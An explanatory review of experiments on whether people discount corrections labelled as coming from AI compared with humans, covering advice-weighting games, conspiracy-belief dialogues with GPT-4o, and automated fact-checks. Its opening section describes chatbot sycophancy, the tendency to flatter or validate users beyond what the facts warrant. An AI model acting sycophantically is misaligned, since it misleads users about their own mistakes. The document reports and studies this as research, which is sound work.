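# Do people discount unwelcome corrections from AI more than from humans?

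## What would show that people discount AI corrections more than human ones?

AI chatbots often tell users that they are mistaken about their code, their medical beliefs or their part in a quarrel. Researchers in psychology, education and computer science have tested whether people dismiss these corrections more readily than the same corrections from a person. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 comment on each learner's code in an online programming tutorial. One learner had defined the drawing function twice, and Claude pointed out that only the second version would run. Another had given all three corners of a triangle the same coordinates, and Claude pointed out that this makes a single point. The first learner knew that the criticism came from an AI, but Morris and Maes had told the second that it came from a human teaching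 assistant.

An *unwelcome correction* tells someone that something they believe, did or made is wrong, when they would prefer it to be right. Corrections of coding slips are a mild case, since most beginners want to hear about them. An AI tool's criticism of academic peer reviewers' draft reviews is a clearer example. One reviewer in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) complained, "I don't like this AI. It's like a critic." Another read the AI's comments and ignored them, but also found them generic and worthless, so ignoring them may have been sound judgement.

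Several psychological habits can lead people to discount a correction. *Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) measured it in a laboratory by paying participants more for one of two possible answers, which moved their stated beliefs 1.7 percentage points towards the better-paid answer. *Source derogation* means lowering one's opinion of the messenger to avoid accepting the message. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*, the marketing researcher Stefano Puntoni describes something close to it, saying that customers who get bad news blame the decision-maker "no matter who or what made the decision". *Algorithm aversion* means preferring human judgement to a machine's even when the machine is at least as accurate, and it can apply to good news as much as to bad.

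Other tendencies could make people more willing to accept corrections from AI. The *machine heuristic* is a mental shortcut that leads people to see machines as objective, precise and free of personal motives. A correction from a person also carries a *face threat*, because it can threaten the recipient's wish to be approved of or to be left to decide for themselves, and a correction from an AI may pose less of one. People could feel *reactance*, which is resistance to a perceived threat to their freedom to decide, towards either source. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that is similarly mixed. Readers often marked down writing and news for AI involvement, while people making decisions sometimes relied on AI or preferred it.

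The answer matters for attempts to reduce *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Myra Cheng and colleagues have found it to be common in leading chatbots. Developers can train a model to disagree when the user is wrong, but this helps only if the user takes the disagreement seriously. If people heavily discount corrections from AI, many will keep their mistaken views even when a chatbot is more honest, and there is a case for having a human deliver the most important corrections. If they don't, making sure the AI is right is the harder problem.

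### Three comparisons

Some experiments compare an AI that agrees with people to an AI that disagrees with them. Developers need this comparison to predict what will happen when a chatbot stops flattering its users, but it cannot reveal a discount specific to AI, because people also dislike being contradicted by other people. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked participants to state a belief, showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise. In 3,122 cases, a participant who was at least 90% sure of one answer barely moved when the AI recommended the other. On the next task, these participants revised their belief 10.7% of the time, against 22.0% in all other cases. They may have lost faith in the AI, but such cases come disproportionately from people who seldom revise anything, and the same people might have become just as unresponsive to a human adviser.

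A *label experiment* randomly attributes the same text, or text from the same system, to an AI or to a human. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes one in which an AI argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", which many took to mean a human. Any difference in response is the *label effect*, which comes only from believing that the source is an AI rather than a human.

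Label experiments need careful design. The human label has to name some kind of human, so a gap between "AI" and "expert" may partly reflect the expert's rank. Timing can also distort the comparison, since an AI normally answers at once and a person doesn't. Morris and Maes therefore delayed the feedback by 60 seconds under both labels, and added a third group that got AI-labelled feedback after five seconds. The longer wait by itself led learners to write more complex programs. If the AI feedback had been instant and the human feedback slow, that difference would have looked like an effect of the human label.

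The third comparison is between corrections written by actual AI systems and corrections written by actual people. It measures the *total effect*, which includes differences in what the two say. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave a language model, education experts and student teachers identical instructions for commenting on a lesson goal containing three mistakes. The model's comments averaged 234 words and identified 2.3 mistakes, close to the experts' 249 words and 2.2 mistakes, while the students' averaged 130 words and 1.2 mistakes. If recipients then fix more after reading the AI's comments than after reading a fellow student's, that result alone doesn't show whether they respect the AI or just received more information. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) gives this as the reason for experiments that put different labels on identical feedback.

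A school or clinic choosing between an AI and a member of staff may care most about the total effect, but a total effect of zero can hide a large discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's correction moves people 12 points when they think a human wrote it and 8 points when they know an AI did, while a real person's weaker correction also moves them 8 points. The total effect is zero, even though knowing the source has reduced the effect of the AI's correction by a third. The published evidence roughly fits this pattern. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), found that language models most often persuade about as well as people do, and that an explicit AI label often makes the same text less persuasive.

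### Putting a number on the discount

Where the answer is a quantity, researchers usually calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Someone who first guesses 60, receives advice of 80 and moves to 65 gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Moving to 70 would give it a weight of 0.5. If people typically move to 65 when the advice is labelled as coming from an AI and to 70 when it is labelled as coming from a human, they give the AI's advice half as much weight.

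A low weight on AI advice does not by itself show that people discount AI more than humans, because they also underweight human advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people weight their own opinion above a human adviser's, and Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3. As the latter title suggests, some people decline advice, some adopt it outright and some compromise, and an average hides these differences. An average of 0.25 could mean that everybody moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that one person in four adopted it completely and the other three ignored it. The share of people who do not change their answer at all may therefore be a better measure of dismissal than the mean.

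For beliefs and attitudes, where there is no advised number to move towards, the *discount* is the share of a human-labelled correction's effect that disappears under an AI label:

discount = 1 − (change under the AI label / change under the human label)

Both changes must be measured against a control group that received no correction, because answers drift when researchers ask the same question twice. Suppose belief in a rumour falls by 14 points under the human label and 9 under the AI label, an apparent discount of 36%. If belief in the control group also falls by 4 points, the corrections account for drops of only 10 and 5 points, and the discount is 50%.

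In *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, the conversation shifted belief, net of the control group, by 13.76 points under a human label and 7.89 points under an AI label. The gap of 5.87 points is a discount of about 43% (5.87/13.76). The 95% confidence interval on the gap runs from 2.58 to 9.17 points, so the discount could be anywhere from 19% to 67%, even with the human-label figure held fixed. A percentage discount looks more exact than it is because it divides one uncertain number by another, and it means very little when the human-label shift is close to zero.

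Some people also appear to dismiss a correction when they haven't noticed that it disagrees with them, and this shouldn't count as discounting. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) classified people's belief changes once by the side the AI had actually taken and once by the side they thought it had taken, and the results differed noticeably.

### Is it the bad news or the machine?

Even a large, well-measured discount on unwelcome corrections from AI might only reflect general algorithm aversion. To show that people especially resist *unwelcome* messages from AI, an experiment has to vary both the source of the message and whether it is welcome. The table gives an invented example, in points of belief change after subtracting the change in a control group.

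| Message | From AI | From a human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Unwelcome | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Unwelcome messages moved people 5 points less when they came from AI than when they came from a human. Welcome messages also moved people 2 points less, which reflects a general discount on AI messages. The remaining 3 points are the evidence that people resist AI more when its message is unwelcome. An experiment that tested only unwelcome messages would have attributed all 5 points to that extra resistance. Comparing only the AI messages with each other would mislead in the other direction, since the unwelcome ones moved people slightly more than the welcome ones, but people who already agree with a message have less room to move.

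The result can depend on whether the discount is measured in points or percentages. In the table, the discount is 33% for welcome messages and 50% for unwelcome ones, and the gap in points is also larger for unwelcome ones, so both measures show extra resistance. If the AI's unwelcome messages had moved people 6.7 points instead of 5, the discount would have been 33% for both kinds of message, but the gap in points would still have been larger for unwelcome ones. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the data.

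The test also needs many more participants. With 200 people in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual changes, the 5-point gap is 2.5 times its standard error, which most researchers would accept as a finding. The 3-point excess is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Raising that to 2.5 would take around 1,100 people per cell.

In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies that varied both whether an algorithm or a person decided on customers' applications and whether the applications were accepted or rejected. Customers reacted less positively to an acceptance when it came from an algorithm, but this difference was smaller for rejections, which is evidence against a special resistance to bad news from machines. However, rejecting an application is different from arguing that the customer is mistaken, and the studies didn't measure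 whether customers changed their minds about themselves.

### Opinions of the adviser are not changes of mind

In many studies, people rate how competent, trustworthy or helpful the source was, but these ratings can mislead about how people act on the advice or feedback. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Böhm and colleagues in which revealing that an AI had written some advice lowered its rated competence but left people just as willing to follow it. In Morris and Maes's study, learners rated the feedback about equally helpful whether it was labelled as human or AI, but those who believed the assistant was human worked longer.

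Nahar and colleagues showed 505 people the same online comments under different source labels. Average trust in the commenter was 3.69 out of 5 under a human label and 2.93 under an AI label, yet people rated the logically sound comments similarly under both labels. They rated comments containing a fallacy as more logical when they thought a human had written them (3.35 against 2.53). The AI label made readers harder on bad arguments but not on good ones, so accepting less of what an AI says is not always a mistake.

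Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence, because people can follow a correction without believing it. Jacobsen and colleagues told participants to carry out the feedback's suggestions and leave their own ideas aside. They found that beliefs about the source did not predict how many suggestions people used, but given those instructions, the result is evidence more about compliance than persuasion.

### When people do not believe the label

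Label experiments depend on participants believing a label that is sometimes false. Morris and Maes told 50 learners that a human assistant was reviewing their code, but 23 did not believe it. The researchers excluded those 23 from the main analysis, as they had planned in advance. The other 27 spent an average of 948 seconds on each module of the tutorial, compared with 741 seconds for learners who were told the assistant was an AI and whose feedback was equally delayed. The difference was statistically significant at the conventional threshold, but not at the stricter one the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes.

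Dropping the disbelievers undoes part of the randomisation, because the human-labelled group loses its suspicious members while the AI-labelled group keeps the unidentified people who would have doubted a human label. Perhaps trusting or enthusiastic learners believe more readily and would have worked longer under any label. Morris and Maes found no significant differences between believers and disbelievers in age, coding experience or attitudes to AI, which is reassuring but not decisive. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that neither balance on measured traits nor equal failure rates across groups rules out bias, since different kinds of people may fail the check under different labels.

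Their safe alternative is to keep everyone in the analysis, which estimates the effect of *attaching* the label. In the tutorial, participants who believed the human label spent 0.61 standard deviations more time than the AI-labelled group, and those who disbelieved it spent 0.70 less. Weighted by their numbers, the two subgroups roughly cancel out, so the human label did not increase the average time spent.

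That zero does not show that believing in a human reader makes no difference, because nearly half of the "human" group thought they were dealing with an AI pretending to be a person. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* cites research in which merely suspecting AI involvement made a message feel less supportive. Such disbelief tends to shrink the measured discount, but excluding the disbelievers may inflate it. Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate a range for the effect on people who would believe either label, but with this much disbelief the range is wide. If everyone in the AI-labelled group believed their label, one end of the range would come from comparing the 27 believers in the "human" group with the slowest 54% of the AI-labelled group, and the other from comparing them with the fastest 54%. Researchers can avoid some of this bias by screening participants before assigning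 labels, since exclusions at that stage cannot depend on the label.

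## Do people give contrary advice less weight when it comes from AI?

In the usual advice experiment, participants answer a question, see an adviser's answer and decide whether to change their own. They earn more for better answers, so ignoring good advice costs them money. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a poster Musso (2023) wrote with Andreas Kappes, describes two investment games of this kind. In each round, players chose an investment, received advice from either an AI or a human, and then made a final choice. The first game had 138 players and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 players and 26 rounds.

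Players in the first game slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 56.78 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human. But they gave human and AI advice about equal weight. Their average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning they moved a little under halfway towards the adviser's recommendation. The second game produced the same results. In 2026, Kappes and colleagues reported three investment experiments with over 1,250 people. Most participants preferred a human adviser, but human and AI advice moved them about equally. The two reports may share participants, so the later one may not be independent confirmation.

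Finding no difference does not rule out a small one. Suppose half of the 578 players had an AI adviser and half a human one, and players' average weights had a standard deviation of 0.25. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would then be about 0.04, roughly a tenth of the average weight. The study could easily miss a 5% discount, but it would almost certainly detect one as large as the 43% discount in the experiment on health conspiracy beliefs.

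Players who strongly preferred human advisers did give AI advice less weight than human advice, while those who strongly preferred AI did the reverse. The average gap could therefore be zero even if people who dislike AI discount its advice, because people who prefer AI would offset them.

The direction of the advice may matter too. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Corin Roberts had 384 people make investment decisions with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. They gave more weight to the human-labelled advice, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had first chosen. Perhaps people want a human's judgement before they take less risk. But advice to invest more also contradicts their first choice, so the result doesn't show that people generally resist being contradicted by AI. The pattern also comes from one half of the data in a single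 student experiment, so it needs to be replicated.

Other financial experiments found that AI had more influence than humans. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people and money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more than those of a financial professional, yet most of them chose the professional as their adviser. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less. This comparison does not separate the effect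 of the adviser being an AI from the effect of what it said, so the chatbot may simply have argued better.

People can also think highly of an AI adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI, another person or nobody, and then decided how much to give. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Since the human advisers had no detectable effect either, the donations can't show whether people gave advice less weight when it came from AI.

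### Deciding whether to listen

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or humans. Over 1,100 online workers did tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and their confidence on a slider, saw advice on the same slider and could then move their mark. Their bonus depended on their answers both before and after the advice. The advice was really the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts added, but half the participants believed it came from an AI. The researchers told everyone that the adviser was right 80% of the time.

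The table shows how often participants in the main US experiments moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width after seeing the advice.

| Task | Moved after human-labelled advice | Moved after AI-labelled advice | Which participants expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Recognising a city | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Guessing income from census data | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
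| Spotting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Human |

The AI label made people more responsive to advice in three tasks and less responsive in the fourth, sarcasm, which was the only one where they expected humans to do better. There, the label cut the number of revisions by about 15%. When people did revise their answers, the weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between the labels in any task. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use the advice and then how far to move, and that the source affects only the first decision. The evidence that the source doesn't affect the second decision is weaker, because the people who revise after AI advice may differ from those who revise after human advice. If the AI label stops the most reluctant people from revising, those who still revise could give the advice as much weight on average as the human-labelled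 group, even if the label reduced the weight each of them gave it.

Expectations about competence could plausibly explain the differences between tasks, but they did not predict behaviour consistently. In the main experiments, people were more likely to revise their answers when the advice came from whichever kind of adviser, AI or human, they thought was better at the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues then repeated the painting task, telling some participants that the advice was 65% accurate and others that it was 95% accurate. The relationship disappeared in the 65% group and was in the opposite direction in the 95% group.

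In another test of the method, 37 dermatologists judged from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They revised 29.7% of their answers after advice labelled as AI and 29.8% after advice labelled as human. With so few participants, such a close match is partly luck. A real colleague might also have had more influence than an anonymous human adviser.

These revision rates combine advice that supports a person's first answer with advice that contradicts it. Someone who leans towards "sarcastic" and hears that the adviser agrees may move the slider further in that direction, which counts as a revision just as a retreat does. Vodrahalli and colleagues did separate the two kinds of advice. Holding other factors constant, the odds of revising were nearly five times as high after contradiction, partly because people who are already certain have no room to become more so. But that estimate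 pools the AI and human labels, so it doesn't show whether people respond less to contradiction from an AI. Because the researchers published their data, someone could test whether the label mattered more for contradictory advice without running a new experiment.

### When an AI contradicts a confident answer

The most detailed evidence on contradiction comes from *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here the hidden way an AI arrives at its recommendation. Each of 377 US participants saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw a recommendation from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The researchers randomly picked one estimate, from before or after the advice, to determine each participant's chance of a $6 bonus, so participants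 had a reason to take both their initial and revised estimates seriously.

Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. They moved away from it less than 2% of the time, so there was almost no sign of people becoming more sure of their original view when the AI disagreed. The average includes many cases where the AI agreed with participants, and in those cases their estimates barely changed if they were already at least 90% sure.

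Contradiction had a much larger effect. When participants put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI recommended "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they put it at 90% or more and the AI recommended "under 21", their average estimate fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. People who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer moved about 8 points. The confident participants moved more partly because they had further to go, but they also covered a larger share of the distance to complete certainty in the AI's answer, 20% to 30% compared with roughly 15% for those who were nearly undecided.

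That range resembles the usual weight of 0.2 to 0.3 that people give to human advice. The comparison is loose, because "more likely" is not a number and the tasks differ, but it doesn't suggest an unusually large discount. The averages also hide the confident participants who hardly revised their answers when the AI contradicted them. After the researchers controlled for other differences, these disagreements had almost no association with how much people revised on the next task, which is evidence against a loss of trust in the AI.

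Telling people how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their estimates. About half the participants learned that it was right roughly 76% of the time, better than most humans, and saw its success rates for each age group alongside every recommendation. In a survey afterwards, they put its accuracy at 68.2% on average, close to the 67.0% estimated by participants who had received no information. Either they did not absorb the information or they did not fully believe it.

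Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI's advice more closely. If each estimate is counted as a verdict for whichever side of 50% it fell on, they were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. They gained about 30% of the improvement they would have made by copying it. But none of them received advice from a human, and the researchers state that they did not design the experiment to compare AI with other sources. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people consulted seven artificial advisers and gave too much weight to their own judgement, much as people do with human advisers.

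Guessing a stranger's age is also an odd test of how people respond to unwelcome corrections. Participants typically gave their first estimate within four seconds, so even an estimate of 97% was usually a quick judgment rather than a belief they had defended to others. Most would have had little reason to want the person in the photograph to be over 21, apart from wanting to have been right.

An experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld comes closer to isolating disagreement, because the AI-labelled advice always differed from the participant's first answer. Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* that 440 people played a money-sharing game after a short conversation with another player. Each predicted how much the other player had given them, then saw a supposed AI estimate that the researchers had set above or below the prediction.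 Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected it. People can apparently take the disagreement seriously without changing their answer, so counting only changed answers may exaggerate how often they dismiss an AI.

The experiment also suggests that refusing the advice is sometimes sensible. Among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. But the experiment had no group without advice, so some of the lost confidence might have come from answering the question again. All the advice was also labelled as coming from AI, so the experiment cannot show whether disagreement from a human would have unsettled people more.

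### Choosing an adviser is a different decision

Much of the belief that people resist machines comes from studies of which adviser they choose. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 because people offered a statistical algorithm "often choose the human forecaster" (quoted in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes that this happens particularly after people have seen the algorithm make even one mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation": people often gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two results are compatible because the first concerns which adviser people choose, while the second concerns how much they change their answers after getting advice.

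A later meta-analysis of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, tried to explain when each tendency appears. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises the findings. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a human. For example, people may readily use AI to forecast share prices but want a doctor to diagnose their skin cancer, even when the AI is more accurate, because they feel their own circumstances matter. The sarcasm result fits the capability condition.

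As the investment games show, people who prefer human advisers will not necessarily reject an AI's correction once they have read it. However, the meta-analysis found that reactions to AI were more favourable in measures of attitude than in measures of behaviour. Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, similarly found that people generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to accept it, but showed no significant preference when only evaluating it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found that people judging answers to economics questions did not systematically favour those they thought a human had written.

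The investment games found a preference for humans that hardly affected behaviour, while the meta-analyses suggest that AI's disadvantage is in behaviour. Part of the explanation may be that "behaviour" includes choosing an adviser or accepting a health plan, neither of which requires anyone to admit a mistake. The kind of decision probably matters too. The second meta-analysis found that the preference for human advice weakened when a decision had little personal relevance. Guessing a stranger's age or investing an experimenter's money has very little, so advice about someone's own health is a harder test of whether people will accept AI advice.

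## Do false beliefs survive better when the correction is labelled as AI?

People who have believed a conspiracy theory for years probably care more about it than about whether a stranger in a photograph is over 21. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports the label experiment that PsyPost described, which tested whether people give up such beliefs less readily when they think an AI is arguing with them. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who had none described another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, exchanged two rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4o, and rated it again. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to lower participants' confidence using facts and evidence.

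The researchers labelled GPT-4o as either an AI or an expert. They also varied its tone, giving half the participants neutral prose and half a more human, conversational style. The final sample was 955 people, 506 with a conspiracy belief and 449 with another unwarranted belief, all at least 50% confident at the start. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy beliefs and 5 points for the others. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference for either kind of belief. Participants had apparently noticed the label, because those who thought they were writing to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary.

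### How large a discount could the experiment have missed?

Boissin and colleagues give no confidence interval for the label's effect, but their interval for the difference between the two kinds of belief runs from 2.75 to 7.48 points, or about 2.4 points either side of the estimate. The label also split the sample into two groups of similar size, so its margin of error should be about the same. Its p-value was above 0.25, so the estimated gap between the labels was less than about 1.4 points. Adding the margin of error gives a largest plausible label effect of roughly 3.8 points.

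A gap of 3.8 points is well below the 5.87-point gap in the experiment on health conspiracy beliefs, but it is not small as a percentage. Confidence fell by an average of about 7.5 points across the two kinds of belief, so it would mean a fall of 9.4 points under the expert label and 5.6 under the AI label, a discount of 40%. That is the extreme case, and the best estimate is at most about 17% and could just as well be zero or negative.

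The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. It favoured a model without label or tone over the full model by more than 500,000 to 1. The simpler model left out six terms (the label, the tone and four interactions), so this ratio reflects the combined evidence against all six. If each contributed equally, the evidence against a label effect would be about 9 to 1, since 9 to the sixth power is roughly 530,000. That is respectable evidence but leaves room for doubt.

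It is also unclear how people understood the expert label, since it never stated that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was a person, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. If everyone in that last group believed the partner was human, about four in five people took the label as intended, and the effect of believing in a human partner could be as large as 4.7 points. If many of them had doubts, the effect could be larger. Belief change was similar among people who thought the partner was human and people who suspected an AI, which is mildly reassuring, but people were not randomly assigned to those beliefs.

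More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%). If those who left were the most stubborn believers, the expert label would have looked more persuasive than it was. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, and still found no significant difference.

### A chatbot, an expert or a stranger

*Artificial Influence?*, a preregistered study by Natasha Goel and colleagues, partly separates the effect of labelling a source as human from the effect of labelling it as an expert. Its 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those assigned to a conversation exchanged up to five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, believing they were talking to ChatGPT, to an expert on the topic, or to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

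People became less certain of their false belief whether the correction was labelled as coming from ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow respondent, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not. So there is no sign that people discount a correction from ChatGPT relative to one from an ordinary person, though they may discount it relative to one from an expert.

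"May" is needed because these results don't establish a significant gap between ChatGPT and the expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certainty fell by 10 points with the fellow-respondent label, 12 with the ChatGPT label and 14 with the expert label, and that each comparison had a margin of error of 3 points. Only the 4-point gap between the expert and the fellow respondent would be significant, even though ChatGPT was halfway between them. An expert advantage of this size would also fit the results of Boissin and colleagues, whose vaguer label may have made the expert less impressive.

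Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, reports that certainty fell for every false belief associated with Democrats and for most of those associated with Republicans. The exceptions were Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, which hardly changed. Partisanship alone can't explain this, because other highly partisan beliefs weakened. One participant who initially believed there was widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election ended up choosing the statement that there was none. Goel describes these patterns across all the labels, so the two exceptions are evidence of resistance to GPT-4o's arguments, regardless of who participants were told was making them.

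The study also tested whether people accept corrections from AI because of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are neutral and well informed. If so, the ChatGPT label should work best on people who see AI that way, but the study found no such pattern.

### Messages that persuade without correcting

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) provide a more precise estimate, though not for corrections, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third wasn't told who wrote it. The messages shifted support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

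The AI label reduced this shift by 1.04 points compared with the human label, about a tenth of the average effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.89 points to an increase of 0.80, so a discount of about a quarter is possible, but one of 43% is very unlikely. Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference (0.11 points). It also had no significant effect on how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they intended to share it.

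Most participants believed what they read about the author (94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group). When Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who didn't, as planned, the gap widened to 1.82 points and fell just short of significance. Such exclusions can introduce bias, but there were far fewer than in Morris and Maes's coding study. Older participants did respond significantly less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. However, this was one of several subgroup comparisons, and it would need to be replicated before anyone concluded that older people discount AI.

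The researchers chose policies that people rarely discuss or argue about, so that participants would be open to persuasion. Nobody had to give up a belief they had just defended, so a small or absent label effect under those conditions is weak evidence of how people react when an AI tells them they are wrong.

It isn't obvious that an AI label should matter more when the correction is unwelcome. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, misleading information about trickle-down economics swayed people whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human. The paper suggests that the source usually matters less to people with strong views, because they judge information mainly by whether it fits what they already think. If so, they might be hard to persuade but reject a correction from a human almost as readily as one from an AI,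 which would make the AI discount small.

### When people think the AI has taken sides

Boissin told PsyPost that source effects may still matter in other settings, and that the team planned to test an AI framed as "an adversarial or low-trust source". DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) have since run a similar test in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold.

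Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. The strongest warning therefore removed 28% of the correction's effect (confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who initially agreed strongly with the misconception, it reduced the share who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%.

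In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote and argued more, with little sign that they had stopped paying attention or dismissed the evidence. Motivated reasoning can evidently lead people to argue vigorously with a chatbot, which is easy to mistake for engaging with its evidence.

This was not a label experiment, because everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and a similar accusation might undermine a human expert just as much. But the result suggests that the label effect depends on what people associate with AI at the time. Gallegos and colleagues tested Americans in 2024, and a label that did almost no harm then could do more if many people came to see chatbots as belonging to the other party.

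### Do people believe an automated fact-check?

Fact-checks on social media give an AI much less space to explain itself than conversations do, and many consist of a verdict and a sentence or two of reasons. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when such a verdict is politically inconvenient. Participants read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. An AI fact-checker then corrected it, stating that gun ownership had not changed over the period. This correction was unwelcome for supporters of gun control, while opponents had reason to like it.

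In the first study, with 302 people, participants who were more liberal and more supportive of gun control continued to believe the false claim more than others did. Trust in AI strongly predicted how reliable participants found the fact-checker, but it did not significantly predict whether they still believed the claim.

In the second study, 1,072 people read that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Those who read the higher figure believed the claim about half a point less on a seven-point scale, and their politics predicted their belief less strongly. In what looks like source derogation, supporters of gun control rated the fact-checker as less reliable than opponents did, especially when its stated accuracy was 67%.

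But some of this resistance may be sound reasoning, as Amaddio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a claim is true, and a fact-checker tells them it is false. If the fact-checker is right 67% of the time, whether claims are true or false, they should still be 82% sure by the rules of probability. If it is right 97% of the time, they should be only 22% sure. It is more surprising that the 97% figure didn't help more. Participants may not have believed it, since they rated that system only slightly more reliable than the 67% one, at 4.99 against 4.53 out of 7.

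The studies can't show a discount on AI, because no participant received the correction from a human. They also lacked a group that saw no correction, and supporters of gun control presumably found the claim more plausible from the start. The same laboratory's earlier data support this, with a correlation of 0.44 between support for gun control and belief in the claim among roughly 1,500 people who saw it uncorrected. After the AI correction, the correlation was 0.34 in the 67% group and 0.23 in the 97% group. The samples are different, but the comparison suggests that the correction narrowed the political gap in belief without closing it.

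Two other projects did compare AI and human fact-checks, and neither found that the AI label made a fact-check less effective. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated how believable news posts were after seeing a fact-check from an AI, one from a human, or none. AI fact-checks lowered belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source.

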